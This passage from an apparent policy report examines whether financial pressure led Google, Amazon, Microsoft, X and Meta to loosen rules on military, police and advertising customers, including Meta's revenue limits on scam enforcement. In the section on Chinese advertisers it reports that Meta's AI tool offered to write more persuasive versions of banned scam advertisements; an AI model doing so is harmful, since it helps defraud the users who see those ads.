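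Google Cloud was losing money and trailing two larger rivals when it gave up this work. It lost $4.3 billion in 2018 on sales of $5.8 billion. In emails leaked to reporters that spring, managers hoped Maven would grow from about $15 million a year to $250 million, which would have been about 4% of the unit's sales. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not need the money, as it made more than $30 billion in profit that year, mostly from advertising.

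The staff also had bargaining power, because AI researchers were scarce in 2018 and rivals wanted to hire them. A wave of resignations would probably have cost Google more than the contract was worth.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract went beyond its security certifications. Without those certifications, Google might have lost the bid anyway.

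### Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. The Associated Press reported that the companies provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli military under the contract.

Google's principles did not forbid this. Data storage and general-purpose AI tools are not designed mainly as weapons, even if an army uses them to help choose targets. Google had also said it would keep working with militaries. The pledge limited what Google would build far more than whom it would serve. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Google's lawyers and advisers had warned the company before it signed the contract that Israel could use the service in ways linked to human rights violations in the West Bank.

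Nimbus was a small contract for Google. If the two companies split the money equally over the contract's first seven years, each would get about $86 million a year, less than half a percent of Google Cloud's 2021 sales. Winning a national government as a customer probably mattered more, because Google was still trying to persuade other governments to trust it with their data.

In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending Israel's access, even if its agencies break the companies' terms. If so, Israel has an exception like the one in AT&T's pink contract, but it covers a whole government. Google has said that its ordinary terms apply to Nimbus. Emaan Haseem, a former Google engineer, told the Associated Press that she had helped test a "sovereign cloud", whose servers were so separate that Google could not see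 or track the data on them. She later learned from press reports that Google was building one for Israel. If Google cannot see what a customer does on its servers, it cannot enforce its terms there, even if the contract allows it to.

### Amazon and the police

Amazon sold police forces a tool called Rekognition, which compares a face in a photograph with a database of faces. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested it on members of Congress, and it wrongly matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the test used a lower confidence setting than the company recommended to police. Open MIC's *Microsoft Agrees to Human Rights Review in Deals With Law Enforcement, Government* mentions shareholder requests about the tool's human rights effects, but Amazon kept selling it.

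On 10 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using Rekognition's face matching for a year. It said this would give Congress time to pass a law. IBM had left the face recognition business two days earlier, and on 11 June Microsoft said that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law. Congress did not pass one, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice.

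Amazon paused police use of Rekognition in June 2020, during a national recession, but sales at its cloud unit grew by 30% that year as offices and shops moved online. The Washington Post had reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the best-known users of Rekognition, paid about $7 a month for its searches. At that price, Amazon would have lost little even if every police force in the country had been a customer, and continuing to sell to police in June 2020 would have brought terrible publicity.

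Amazon's pause covers face matching in criminal investigations. It has exceptions, such as searches for missing people, and does not apply to Rekognition's other features. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that the pause was still in force and that nothing in the disclosure showed that the FBI was violating it. Amazon may be right, since Rekognition can also search video for objects and text, but outsiders cannot verify this.

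### The slowdown of 2022 and 2023

Interest rates rose in 2022, and many companies looked for ways to cut their cloud bills. In the middle of 2023 Amazon's cloud sales were growing by 12% a year, and Google Cloud's growth fell to 22% that autumn. Amazon as a whole lost $2.7 billion in 2022. Between late 2022 and the spring of 2023, Amazon, Microsoft and Google announced about 49,000 job cuts.

None of the three is known to have relaxed a published rule on government customers in those two years. Microsoft tightened its rules in June 2022, when it limited who could use its face recognition and withdrew tools that were supposed to read people's emotions. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But it had decided to bid in November 2021, when its cloud sales were growing by nearly half each year, and its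 principles allowed such work. Google kept its pledge on weapons through the slowest year of growth its cloud business had had.

Two sales to Israel come closer to a loosening of use policies. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the Israeli army began buying GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, through Azure in August 2023. At the time, OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses. The army could still buy the model because it was a customer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and not of OpenAI. There is no evidence that slow growth was the reason for the sale.

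The other case is Google's behaviour after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. According to Palestina Komitee's *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft’s top AI customers*, a copy of an article by Drop Site News, Google hurried to give Israel's defence ministry more access to its AI because it feared that the military would turn to Amazon. The documents describe a fear of losing an existing customer to a competitor, though the timing also fits the downturn explanation, since Google Cloud was about to report its slowest growth yet.

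Sales did not fall at any of these three cloud companies, so their records do not rule out that a slump would loosen their rules. Amazon's cloud profit rose in both years, and Google's cloud unit made its first annual profit in 2023.

The slowdown may have had a less direct effect. Employees who had just watched thousands of colleagues lose their jobs were probably less willing to threaten to resign than employees were in 2018, and the companies had less reason to fear resignations.

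### Google drops the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. The new principles promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", along with respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). These principles describe how carefully Google will work instead of ruling out particular applications, so it is much harder to show that Google has broken them.

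Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018, and Fortune (2025) quoted their description of a "global competition" for leadership in AI. They also said that democracies should lead the development of AI. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) treated this passage as Google's answer to their questions.

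The first reason explains why Google would want to rewrite the principles but not why it would delete the promise about weapons, which more capable AI arguably makes more important. The competition argument is better, but it depends on who the competitor is. Refusing weapons work might leave democracies weaker against China, but it would leave only Google weaker against Microsoft or Amazon. OpenAI had removed its own ban on military use in January 2024, so Google would have been turning down work that a close rival could now take.

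A shortage of money is a poor explanation. Google Cloud kept the pledge through five years of losses and dropped it after a year in which it made $6.1 billion. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the blog post came out shortly before Alphabet's annual results. Those results disappointed investors because cloud growth had slowed from 35% to 30% over one quarter. But Alphabet's finance chief said that demand had exceeded the computing capacity Google could supply, so Google was not desperate for new customers.

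Alphabet faced some pressure from spending, as it planned to invest about $75 billion in 2025, mostly in servers and data centres, up from $52.5 billion the year before. It could pay for this from the cash its business generated, so it was a strong company preparing to grow.

Donald Trump had returned to the presidency two weeks before the deletion, and his administration wanted American AI companies to work with the armed forces. Pichai attended the inauguration. The deletion let Google offer more in the competition for Pentagon AI contracts, which continued into 2026. The effects of politics and competition cannot be separated by timing alone, because the new president enlarged the military market as rivals were entering it.

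In a published letter to Google, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, complained that the company's new language was vague. He pointed out that the blog post did not openly mention the deletion. Neither Hassabis nor Manyika explained in the post why the company needed to be free to build weapons.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus. After it lost, its executives "looked with envy" at Amazon and Google, according to Palestina Komitee's *Revealed*, a copy of a Guardian report. Microsoft still kept a large business with the Israeli military. The Associated Press saw a document describing a three-year, $133 million contract with the defence ministry that began in 2021. The contract made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. Shehadi (2026), in *Revealed*, reported another contract, signed in 2024 and worth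 $125 million, though Microsoft did not confirm what it covered.

In late 2021 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, met Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, reported in August 2025 that Nadella had supported a plan to give the unit a separate, customised area within Azure. The unit then stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank there. According to leaked documents, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence officers said they had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

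Microsoft said Nadella had attended for only ten minutes. It said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians. One intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could have worked out that civilians were being surveilled, since the unit had told them it had run out of space for audio files.

Microsoft's contract did not permit the storage project. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) described Israel's defence ministry as an ordinary commercial customer that had to follow its acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct, and in August it confirmed that its standard terms prohibit storing recordings from the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had given the Israeli government emergency help beyond the contract in the weeks after 7 October 2023, to help rescue hostages, and said it had refused some requests.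 The storage project had started almost two years before this temporary exception, in a boom year, and Microsoft had not enforced its surveillance rule from the start.

Microsoft expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and its staff called it "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025*. Earnings of $500 million over five years would average $100 million a year, or about 0.13 percent of that revenue.

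The sums mattered more to Microsoft's business in Israel than to the company as a whole. The Associated Press cites an internal document in which the military accounted for half the revenue of Microsoft's consulting unit. This must mean the Israeli unit, since Microsoft's consulting business takes in billions worldwide. A country manager could therefore have a lot to lose from asking questions, even though headquarters did not.

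### A review that did not open the files

Microsoft announced in May 2025 that its first review had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the Guardian's August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct another review. The lawyers examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft says it does not examine customers' content in such investigations. On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.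 Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions but continued to provide other services, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft's own records supported the story, and at least some of them existed when the first review found nothing. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources outside the company with information Microsoft could not reach. Privacy rules do make such abuse hard to detect, but they do not explain why Microsoft had not asked what a signals intelligence unit was doing with so much storage. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a Globes report that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open with headquarters. The head of the Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026, and Microsoft's French business temporarily took over its management.

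The cut-off did little to stop the surveillance. An Israeli official told CNN it had not impaired the military's operations, according to Straight Arrow News' *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups treated the decision as a first step and asked Microsoft to review the rest of its work with Israeli authorities.

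Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter checks before the company signs national security contracts, regular reviews when political conditions change, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. The checks before signing are the most useful, because Microsoft will not look at a customer's data afterwards. In 2021, about a month before Nadella met Sariel, Microsoft agreed under pressure from shareholders to an outside review of how its sales to police and governments affected human rights. It said then that the review would not cover every contract.

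### Petitions, sackings and leaks

Staff protest worked at Google in 2018 but has been less effective since. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people over a sit-in against its work with Israel, saying they had disrupted the workplace and made colleagues feel unsafe. Microsoft fired two workers that October for helping to organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians. When protesters occupied Smith's office in August 2025, Microsoft did not halt its Israeli contracts, and it dismissed employees who had taken part, Capital Brief reported.

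The Maven petition had three advantages over these protests. It had thousands of signatures, Google could drop the contract without breaking a long commitment, and researchers could easily leave at the time. The Nimbus contract runs for years, and leaving it early could have brought a lawsuit as well as bad publicity.

Even so, staff indirectly brought about Microsoft's change of course. Much of what reporters published in 2025 came from leaked company documents and interviews with current and former employees, and Microsoft acted within seven weeks of the August investigation. In July, 60 investors had asked for better monitoring of customers, but they held only $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion. Press reports precise enough for lawyers to check against Microsoft's records succeeded after a year of protests had failed. In the earlier arithmetic, the leak turned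 a possible scandal into an actual one, while the customer's payment stayed tiny.

### A duty to elected governments

Executives at all three companies have argued that selling to democratic governments is a duty. In October 2018, a week after Google withdrew from bidding for the $10 billion Pentagon contract, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which was then the favourite to win it, said the United States would be in trouble if technology companies refused to work with its defence department. Nadella said in 2019 that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. The argument is that voters can remove a government that misuses technology but not a chief executive who decides which armies may have it, and that a company that refuses to sell gives up any influence over how the technology is used.

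The argument is strongest where the people affected can vote. American voters can change the policy on drones, at least in principle, and can punish a police force that misuses face recognition. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the Israeli government is not accountable to them. The claim about influence is also weak if the company cannot see what the customer is doing, as with a sovereign cloud. In September 2025, Smith wrote that Microsoft was not a government and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers", without relying on either claim.

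Critics say that revenue drove the decisions, and point to Microsoft's forecast for Unit 8200, the discounts it gave the Israeli military and Google's haste in October 2023. This evidence clearly shows that the companies wanted the business, but it is weaker evidence that they needed it, because the sums were small and Google dropped its pledge while its cloud unit was making record profits. The documents most often describe a fear that a rival would get the customer, and that fear was as strong in the boom of 2021 as in the slowdown.

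Globes reported in 2026 that Israel's defence ministry had moved much of its cloud work from Microsoft to Amazon and Google, and wanted to renew with Microsoft on a smaller scale, mainly for office software.

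## X and Meta: advertising rules after the slump of 2022

Cloud sales kept growing through 2022 and 2023, but companies that depend on advertising had a slump. Advertisers cut their budgets as interest rates rose, and revenue fell at both Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta recovered within a year, but Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X the next July, still has not. This makes it possible to compare a company short of money with one that has plenty.

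### How a platform chooses its advertisers

An advertising platform has millions of customers and meets almost none of them, so it selects them mainly through software. It first decides how much to find out about a business before selling it ads. Most advertisers on Meta's platforms need only a user account, which requires a name, a birthdate, and an email address or phone number. Meta may never check the name or birthdate. Google announced in 2020 that it would verify the identity of all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them.

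A platform's advertising rules ban some categories, such as scams and illegal drugs, and restrict others, such as gambling, to certain places or licensed sellers. AI developers face the same choices now that ChatGPT carries advertisements. Advertising rules can cover less than they appear to. Police in Singapore once sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its written policies. The rest included offers of 80% off designer clothes and advertisements for fake concert tickets.

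Finally, the platform decides how sure it must be before banning someone. Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems calculate at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to internal documents that Reuters revealed in late 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles.

Banning an advertiser makes sense when p × H > (1 − p) × V, where p is the chance that the advertiser is a fraudster, H is how bad it is to leave a fraudster in place and V is how bad it is to ban an honest business. At Meta's threshold of 95%, the two sides are equal when V is 19 times H, so Meta was acting as if banning one honest advertiser were as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. It would have banned none of 100 advertisers who each had an 80% chance of being fraudsters.

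Some caution about banning advertisers is reasonable, since a wrongful ban can ruin a small shop that depends on Facebook. But Meta loses money when it bans an honest advertiser, whereas the fraudsters it keeps pay it for advertisements while users bear most of the losses.

Since 2024, Meta has charged suspected fraudsters below the threshold extra to win auctions for advertising space, a practice it called "penalty bids". The bids make scams less profitable and reduce the number of people who see them, but Meta also earns more from each scam advertisement that still runs. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said tests of the bids showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue overall.

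### Twitter's debt and its missing advertisers

Musk paid $44 billion for Twitter. About $13 billion of this was bank debt that Twitter had to repay. Estimates of the interest ranged from $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, compared with about $50 million in 2021, and Twitter had lost money in most years. Musk had no trouble raising the rest of the price. Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, offered "a billion... or whatever you recommend", according to Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy* (2026).

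Two weeks after buying Twitter, Musk told staff by email that the company might well not survive the coming downturn without substantial income from subscriptions. General Motors, Audi, General Mills and other large advertisers had already paused their spending. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was still losing cash.

| Quarter | Advertising revenue |
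|---|---|
| April to June 2022, the last full quarter before Musk's offer closed with figures | $1,080m |
| April to June 2025 | $450m |
| January to March 2026 | $343m |
| April to June 2026 | $367m |

These figures, from *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (Kirkland, 2026), show a fall of about two-thirds in four years. They draw on the accounts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X.

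The slump in advertising explains little of Twitter's loss of advertising income. Meta sells to many of the same advertisers, and its revenue fell by 1% in 2022 and grew by 16% in 2023, while Twitter's advertising income halved. X's advertising revenue fell by another $595 million in 2024. SpaceX attributed that fall to a "loss of advertising partners" in its share prospectus, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*.

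Musk cut X's costs faster than the advertisers left. In April 2023 he told the BBC that he had reduced the staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. X later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut the staff who enforce its rules, reducing its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 and its directly employed content moderators by about half.

The cuts probably did more than any new customer to keep the company going. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, gives results for the division that holds X and xAI, Musk's AI company. In 2023, when xAI was new, the division had adjusted earnings before interest of $1.2 billion and spent $463 million on equipment. That left about $760 million, less than any of the estimates of the interest due.

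### What X began to allow

| Date | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Blue badges marked accounts whose identity Twitter had checked | Anyone could buy a badge for $8 a month |
| January 2023 | No political or most issue advertising, since 2019 | Advertisements about causes allowed in the United States |
| February 2023 | No cannabis advertising, except for some hemp skin products | Licensed sellers could advertise in US states where cannabis was legal |
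| August 2023 | No advertisements by candidates or parties | Allowed in the United States |
| June 2024 | Adult content tolerated if users marked it as sensitive | A written policy permitted consensual adult content with a label |

All these changes came after the debt and the first departures of advertisers, as the downturn explanation predicts. But the new advertising categories could not have replaced the lost revenue. Twitter's finance chief said in 2019 that political advertising in the 2018 US elections had brought in less than $3 million, about 0.1% of that year's revenue. Legal cannabis sales in the United States were roughly $30 billion a year, so cannabis companies would have had to spend about 7% of their sales revenue on X advertising to replace the roughly $2.2 billion X had lost.

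The paid badges were the change most clearly meant to raise revenue. Within days, impersonators bought badges and posed as well-known companies. A fake account for the drug maker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free, and the real company stopped advertising on Twitter. Twitter suspended the scheme and relaunched it a month later with more checks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the paid badges deceptive.

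Subscriptions to X have grown, but not enough to replace the advertising revenue Twitter had in 2022, which Social Media Today puts at $4.4 billion. It reports that X's Premium plans have about 4.4 million paying subscribers in 2026, fewer than 1% of its users. At $8 a month, they would bring in about $420 million a year, less than a tenth of the 2022 advertising revenue.

The adult content policy changed less than its publicity suggested. Twitter had allowed pornography for years, and the new policy covered posts rather than advertisements. It formally allowed content that advertisers on other platforms already disliked. The Verge reported in August 2022 that Twitter, before Musk arrived, had considered a more lucrative option, letting performers sell adult subscriptions. Although Twitter needed the income, managers shelved the plan in May 2022 after an internal team concluded that the company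 could not reliably detect child abuse images or pictures posted without consent.

### Money or conviction

Musk said of Twitter at a conference in April 2022, "I don't care about the economics at all." His actions as owner partly bear this out. He restored thousands of suspended accounts and ended the rules against COVID-19 misinformation, though neither change had an obvious way to make money. Both alarmed advertisers, who did not want their ads next to abusive posts. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and Apple, Disney and IBM were among the companies that stopped advertising. He then told departing advertisers, in obscene terms, to stay away, though he said in the same interview that their boycott would kill the company.

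Beliefs explain X's looser rules on speech better than a shortage of money does, because those rules cost X far more than they earned. A shortage of money better explains the badges and cannabis advertising. Either could explain the return of political advertising. X said it was extending its commitment to free expression, but it also allowed these ads again in time for the 2024 elections.

The effect of any one change on the advertisers' departure is hard to isolate. Most left before Twitter relaxed its advertising rules, so that change cannot explain the initial departures. The takeover, the layoffs, the badges and Musk's own posts all came within a few weeks. Musk blamed activists for organising a boycott, and in 2024 X sued an advertisers' association and some of its members. The association shut down the unit that advised on harmful content. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission approved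 a merger of two large advertising groups on condition that they did not steer clients' money away from platforms for political reasons. Acting together has become legally riskier for advertisers, who had been the strongest check on X.

X has partly reversed course. In January 2024 it announced plans to hire 100 content moderators in Texas, and in 2026 it told investors that it wanted a larger and more varied group of advertisers. Its revenue has not yet recovered.

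### The order that came with the company

On personal data, the Federal Trade Commission had more influence over Twitter's new owner than advertisers did. In May 2022, five months before the sale, Twitter paid $150 million to settle a case brought by the commission and the Justice Department. The commission said that between 2013 and 2019 Twitter had asked more than 140 million users for phone numbers or email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target those users. This broke a 2011 order. Twitter misused the data in years when its revenue was mostly growing.

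The Federal Trade Commission's 2022 order against Twitter required a privacy and security programme, outside assessments and limits on employees' access to personal data. It still applied after Musk took over. On 10 November 2022 the heads of privacy, security and compliance resigned, and the commission said that no chief executive was above the law.

In December Musk invited outside writers to examine internal records for a series of articles known as the Twitter Files. Lina Khan, who then chaired the commission, told the House Judiciary Committee in a February 2024 letter that investigators had learned Musk directed staff to give an outsider "full access to everything at Twitter". According to the letter, staff prepared a company laptop and an account with wide privileges, but long-serving security employees intervened because they feared the arrangement would expose users' private information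 and violate the order. The writers had to ask employees to look things up for them instead.

Khan concluded that Musk's instruction would have violated the order and that the employees had prevented the violation. The commission has an interest in presenting its order as effective, and Republicans on the committee had accused it of harassing Musk. Still, the letter describes a specific instruction that staff did not carry out. In July 2023, X asked a federal court to lift the order and stop the commission from questioning Musk, and a judge refused that November.

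The order gave employees a legal reason to refuse, which the Google and Microsoft protesters lacked. This only worked if enough of them stayed to use it. The order also did not cover cannabis, politics or pornography, so X could change its rules on those subjects whenever it liked.

### Meta's slump and the fraud team

Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time in 2022, from $117.9 billion to $116.6 billion, and its profit fell by 41% to $23.2 billion. It blamed weak demand and a change by Apple that let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them. It estimated that Apple's change would cost it $10 billion that year. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced another 10,000 cuts the following March.

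The internal documents that Reuters obtained show that enforcement suffered. Meta laid off the entire team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It told safety staff just to "keep the lights on" and to limit their use of its computing power, which it wanted for AI and virtual reality. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports.

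This pattern fits the airline studies. But in 2022 staff were already complaining of a "lack of investment" in detecting scams. Meta classed scams as a minor problem and told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because these scams could upset public figures and advertisers, whom it could lose as customers.

Stone said that Meta had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam advertising. The company could afford to, with record revenue of $134.9 billion in 2023 and $164.5 billion in 2024.

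### A limit on lost revenue

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. Staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud every day, and that these alone earned Meta $7 billion a year.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later found the true share to be lower, but would not give a new figure. He also said the documents gave a selective view. According to Stone, user reports of scam advertisements had fallen 58% in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. The drop in reports may reflect fewer scams, but users may also stop reporting scams when their reports go unanswered.

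Meta planned to reduce the share gradually, to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Because its revenue was growing quickly, the dollar amount would fall more slowly than the share. Revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, so a share of 7.3% would have been $14.7 billion, 12% less than the year before.

In the first half of 2025, the plan barred the team that vetted questionable advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. The limit covered both fraudulent advertisements and honest ones that the team blocked by mistake. Meta was earning about $3.5 billion every six months from the riskiest scam advertisements, so the limit equaled about 4% of that revenue. The team may have been able to block more than 4% of these advertisements,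 because the next bidder takes a blocked advertisement's place and offsets part of the lost revenue. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

Meta was also more lenient with large advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" stayed open after more than 500 strikes.

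Meta's staff explicitly weighed the income from scam advertisements against the likely penalties, as a sound company does with a risky customer. They regarded fines as certain and expected them to reach up to $1 billion, but noted that six months' income from the riskiest scams almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. On those numbers, even a sound company under full scrutiny would accept the customers, because the penalty is too small. Staff wrote that leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, although Stone denied that this was company policy.

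Checking every advertiser's identity would have been a more thorough remedy. Staff estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce Meta's revenue by up to 4.8%. On 2024 figures, a 4.8% loss would be about $7.9 billion a year, several times the fall in revenue during the slump of 2022. According to the documents, Meta could have introduced the checks in any country within six weeks. It prepared to announce such a plan in 2025, then dropped it.

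### Chinese advertisers

China bars its citizens from Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise there to people abroad. Meta's revenue from these advertisers rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, about 11% of its total. Meta calculated that 19% of this Chinese revenue, more than $3 billion a year, came from banned advertising, including ads for scams, illegal gambling and pornography.

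Meta sells mostly through 11 large Chinese agencies, which pass accounts on to smaller agencies that Meta often knows nothing about. As a special protection for the large agencies, Meta leaves up advertisements that its software has flagged until a person reviews them, which can take days. To test the system, Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, told three resellers that he wanted to run banned advertisements promising returns of 10% a week, and all three accepted. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 people, and Meta's AI tool offered to write more persuasive versions.

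In 2024 Meta set up a team to reduce banned advertising, and within six months the team had cut its share of Chinese revenue from 19% to 9%. The company then asked the team to pause. Staff attributed the pause to a change in strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16%.

Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide and had not ordered its closure. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. The rebound is harder to explain away, because Meta had just shown it could halve the problem. Ten percentage points of Chinese revenue are worth about $1.8 billion a year. Meta's total revenue grew by almost $30 billion in 2024, so it could have given up that money and still had a record year.

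In 2023 Meta stopped verifying new Chinese advertising agencies because of the harm they caused. In 2024 it lifted the ban to "unlock" revenue and reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies that it had suspended, according to Fortune (2025). The newly verified agencies were soon bringing in advertising worth $240 million a year, half of which broke Meta's rules. Meta restored the ban late in 2024.

In May 2025 Meta staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertising in a month, most of it under the agencies' special protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the advertising, after checking that the growth team would not object. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

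### Short of money and short of reasons

X loosened its published rules while its income was collapsing. Anyone could read the new rules, and advertisers could respond to them. Meta kept its rules against scams, but managers limited how much enforcing them could cost. The public learned of the limit only from leaked documents, after more than two years of record revenue. Someone who read only the two companies' policies would have concluded that X had loosened its standards and Meta had not.

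Meta did face some revenue pressure, because it planned to invest as much as $72 billion in 2025, largely in AI, and Zuckerberg told investors that the advertising business could pay for it. Managers worried that cutting scam revenue abruptly could upset the company's projections. But Meta had made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, and the employees whom Reuters quotes did not mention AI spending when they explained the limit. The slump seems to have weakened enforcement, which did not fully recover when revenue did. Meta began loosening its controls on Chinese ad sales in the good years.

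Advertisers could also hurt X more than Meta. X took up a small part of most companies' advertising budgets, so they lost little by leaving. When more than 1,000 companies boycotted Facebook in July 2020 over hateful posts, its revenue kept growing because millions of small businesses stayed. Scams also embarrass big brands less than an advertisement next to a racist post does. Scams hurt users most, but users pay Meta nothing and have few places to complain.

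### What regulators and courts have done

Taiwan's rules have had the clearest effect. After scams spread there, the government required Meta to verify every advertiser and threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. The Taiwanese government says that investment scams in advertisements fell by 96% and impersonation scams by 94%. In tests in Taiwan and Singapore, Meta found an immediate drop of up to 29%. The government's figures cover a longer period and also reflect other measures, including its own detection system.

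Meta still recovered much of the money because its software showed the advertisements it had blocked in Taiwan to people in other countries. Staff recognised that this moved the harm to those countries. A rule in one country can therefore leave Meta's revenue almost intact unless other countries adopt it too.

Regulators in Japan were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams, so Meta staff ran the same searches and deleted what they found. They wrote that they wanted such material to be "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Japan did not require Meta to verify advertisers, and Meta adopted the tactic elsewhere. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said correctly that deleting scams from the library also removed them from the platforms. But the deletions also made Meta look cleaner to regulators than it was to ordinary users, who also saw advertisements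 that officials had not searched for.

American courts have mostly sided with Meta in 2026. In June a federal judge threw out a case over fraudulent property advertisements (MediaPost, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*, 2026), and another case over investment scams failed because federal securities law barred the claims (Law360, *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*). Meta's main defence is Section 230, a 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable for what other people post. Meta was using it against a lawsuit over fake investment advertisements that showed real advisers' faces (Stanciuc, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, 2026). In August a judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing a similar suit "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

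Governments have also started to sue Meta over scam advertising. The US Virgin Islands did so in December 2025 and Santa Clara County, California, in May 2026. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to do so. Its attorney general, Peter Neronha, alleges that Meta helped advertisers write, refine and target fraudulent advertisements (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). That allegation offers a way around Section 230, which protects a service only from liability for content that others created. Meta calls the suit unfounded and says that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in the past year and has expanded its checks on advertisers.

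Horwitz and Paul (2026) reported in *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* that the state is seeking a penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers and the surrender of Meta's gains. The day before the state sued, a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion for misleading people about the privacy of their data. The New Mexico case did not concern scams, but the sum is 25 times the most that Meta's staff had expected the company to pay in fines over scams.

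## AI developers and military or foreign government customers, 2024 to 2026
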